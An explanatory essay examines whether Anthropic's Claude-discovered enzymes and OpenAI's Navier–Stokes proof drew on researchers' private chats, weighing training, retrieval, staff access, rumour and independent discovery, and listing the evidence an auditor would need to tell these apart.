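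Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, had studied the same enzymes with colleagues for four years without publishing. They had found the enzymes, which they nicknamed "jumbotrons", in unusually large viruses called jumbo phages. The team regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), which summarises the New York Times's reporting. Mestre told Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, that Claude could also reach parts of his Google Drive and Slack messages (*Claude'un "keşfettiği" buluş üzerinde yıllardır çalışan biyolog, "otonom keşif" tanımına şüpheyle yaklaşıyor*).

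In an interview with CNN, Mestre called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. He had also told the New York Times that he worried about Anthropic training later models on his information. Anthropic replied that Claude was "not trained on any user transcripts" and that the company's molecular biology team had no access to them.

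Anthropic's policy is to train on chats from consumers who allow it, so the company may have meant that denial to cover only the model that did the search. An investigator would have to ask which models and which stages of training it covers.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. This solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The proof is correct, and the dispute is about credit.

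Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with him privately, had spent about a year on the same approach. On 15 August they found a breakdown under a smooth force for the Euler equations, a simpler version without friction. Buckmaster had put drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout the project. Smithsonian Magazine reports that he asked OpenAI staff whether they had trained the model on those sessions or given it access to them. By his account, they told him the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training. He says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used his data, and that he isn't accusing anyone.

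In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI says that it started work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems, and that its agents finished the proof in about 88 hours. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before the pair released it, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, although it thinks this unlikely.

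The denial and the caveat can both be true. Even if nobody at OpenAI opened Buckmaster's sessions, the model might have learned something about his method through training on de-identified data from them.

### How an idea could have travelled

There are five routes to consider in each dispute. Only training and shared memory (including retrieval) would be a cross-user use by the assistant.

| Route | Cross-user use by the assistant? | The enzymes | The proof |
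|---|---|---|---|
| Training on chats | Yes | Anthropic denies it | OpenAI thinks an effect from de-identified usage data unlikely but can't rule it out |
| Shared memory or retrieval | Yes | No reported sign of it | OpenAI says its agents did not see the pair's work |
| Staff reading logs | No | Anthropic says its molecular biology team has no access | OpenAI says nobody accessed specific user data |
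| Word of mouth | No | Other biologists knew of these systems | OpenAI says rumours prompted the project |
| Independent discovery | No | Anthropic says its session records show Claude noticing the repeats | OpenAI says its proofs differ significantly from the pair's |

If an employee had read Mestre's drafts and then told the agents where to search, the company would have misused confidential information. That could be a worse breach than training on the drafts, but the assistant would only have followed instructions. The remedy would also differ, since tighter rules on staff access would not prevent training on users' drafts.

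Word of mouth played some part in the Navier–Stokes case. A rumour that somebody has solved a problem can persuade a company to spend heavily on it, even if the rumour doesn't include the method. Buckmaster suspects that the method reached OpenAI too. He considered it "a bright red flag" that OpenAI's proof used an outside force, because he knew of almost nobody else working that way. OpenAI says it learned of the pair's result for the Euler equations only after completing its own proof.

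There is a reasonable innocent explanation for the outside force. The official problem comes in four versions, and the two that ask for a breakdown allow such a force. OpenAI says it gave all four to different groups of agents, so some would have seen the idea in the question. But Scientific American notes that experts had mostly thought the force unimportant, so a hint to take it seriously would have been valuable. Whether OpenAI received such a hint depends on what the rumours contained, and the training data can't show that.

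### Why similar results prove little

Mestre points out that the two groups found the same genes in the same viruses, not merely similar proteins. This shows that the findings match, but anyone who describes those viruses accurately will describe the same repeats. He also says most of the genomic data behind his work came from public databases. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the New York Times, "Many of us know about these systems."

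Suppose an investigator is 10% sure that a result came from a user's drafts. A matching result would be 95% likely if it came from the drafts, and 80% likely if another team had studied the same viruses independently. Seeing the match should raise the investigator's confidence only to 12%. A shared detail that doesn't follow from the biology is much stronger evidence. Suppose the company's agents had used an odd private nickname, which was 5% likely if they had learned from the drafts and one in 100,000 otherwise. The investigator's confidence would then rise from 10% to 99.8%.

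Complaints also come from the people whose work happens to match. If 1,000 biologists keep unpublished work in an assistant, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of matching a given announcement by coincidence, there is a 63% chance that at least one will find a match, which will look to that person like an extraordinary coincidence.

Mathematicians can also arrive at similar work by building on the same publications. Buckmaster credits Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa with the basic idea of his approach. They had already obtained breakdowns with rougher forces, in papers anyone could read.

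Differences between two proofs also don't rule out that one influenced the other. OpenAI's agents solved the Euler problem without an outside force, while Buckmaster and Alpöge used one. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, said its model had solved it by totally different means, according to Scientific American. This is good evidence that the agents did not copy the pair's Euler proof, but it doesn't exclude a hint about Navier–Stokes, because someone who learns which approach is promising can still write an entirely different proof.

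### Evidence that could separate the routes

A chat can affect a model through training only if it enters the data before the developer stops adding to it. The cut-off date that companies publish may cover only the initial training on general text, so it is often not the relevant one. OpenAI began training the model it used on 28 August, after Buckmaster's breakthrough, and moved its agents to a further-trained version during the project. The dates alone therefore don't rule out influence through training. To rule it out, OpenAI would need to show when it last added user data at each stage.

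Dates would help less with Mestre's complaint. He says his team knew of the repeats more than a year before the announcement, so their chats could be old enough to have entered the training data. An investigator could learn more by checking what type of account the team used and whether its settings allowed training on their chats at the time, and by searching the training data for their text. Membership inference would be a weak substitute for that search because it often does little better than guessing on large models.

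Access logs record who opened a user's data, and when. They could support both companies' statements about their staff, but only if they cover every way staff can reach the data, including support tools, safety reviews and exports to other systems. Anthropic's denial concerns its molecular biology team, so an investigator should also check whether anyone with access spoke to that team. An employee could also learn about a user's work by reading a summary, without opening the chat.

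Records of stored memory and retrieval show what text the model received during a task. If one applicant complained that another's letter contained her unusual legal argument, the visa firm could easily look up which notes the assistant had read before drafting that letter. OpenAI's agents could search a saved copy of the internet, so an investigator would need to check both what the agents had looked up and what the copy contained.

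*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, an Anthropic technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, uses session records as evidence of independent discovery. The records show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats. The researchers also traced this behaviour to signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. These findings make it less likely that Claude was simply recalling somebody's draft. But a session record shows only what the model read and wrote during the task. If training on a draft had made the model more likely to treat such repeats as interesting, the record could look the same.

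A user can prepare for a dispute by planting marker text, an invented detail that nobody else would produce. Mapmakers have done this with streets that don't exist. If a researcher gave a virus a random ten-digit sample number in a private draft, and a model later produced that number when asked about the virus, a coincidence would be practically impossible. The investigator would know that the text had leaked and could use the other records to find out how.

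The marker's absence proves little, because a model may not retain a number it saw once, the company's privacy filters may remove the number, and paraphrasing can drop the number but keep the idea. Mestre's team may have accidentally created a marker with the nickname "jumbotrons". An investigator could search the agents' session records for it, or test a copy of the model from before September, when the nickname appeared in the press.

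The most direct way to test whether training on the disputed chats led to the discovery is to remove them, train the model again and repeat the task, but this would be extremely expensive for a leading model. A cheaper option is to give the task to an older model that the company finished training before the user typed the drafts. If the older model also makes the discovery, the drafts were not necessary for it. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the older model may just be less capable.

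Either comparison needs several attempts, because agents do not find the same things each time. Suppose a search the size of Anthropic's finds the repeats once on average. A single rerun would then miss them 37% of the time by chance, even if the chats had made no difference. Five reruns would all miss them less than 1% of the time.

### What an outside auditor would need to see

Bot Mutiny concluded in early October that none of the reporting it cited settled how Claude came to flag the enzymes. Most of the missing evidence is inside the companies. An auditor would need:

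- the user's dated drafts, account settings and connected services, along with a list of everyone else who had seen the work;
- every version of the model used for the result, and the data added at each stage of training, including summaries or artificial examples made from chats;
- complete access logs, with some assurance that nobody could have altered them;
- all the prompts, retrieved text and outputs from the project, including failed attempts;
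- staff messages and planning documents from before the first prompt;
- a preserved copy of the model to test.

The planning documents matter because people choose where the agents look. Yoon and colleagues say they chose this family of enzymes as a test case because it is widespread and useful in biotechnology. Mestre objects that the task was narrow and that experts had already prepared the data. Dated notes explaining the choice would help show whether anything from his team had influenced it. In OpenAI's case, the most useful messages would be those that first reported the rumours. Its staff also passed the agents' best intermediate ideas from group to group, so an auditor would need the later prompts as well as the first. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts, which would help, but an auditor couldn't tell from prompts alone what was in the training data.

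An auditor would need software to search the 2.7 million messages that OpenAI's agents sent while solving Navier–Stokes. Once a company has de-identified its training data by detaching chats from their accounts, it can't simply look up what it took from Buckmaster. The auditor would have to search for distinctive equations or phrases from his drafts, and could miss a passage that the company had reworded.

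The auditor must also keep each side's secrets from the other. Mestre can't safely send Anthropic his unpublished drafts for its staff to compare with what they already have. An independent auditor could run the search on Anthropic's computers, keep the drafts away from its researchers, and report only the matches and their dates.
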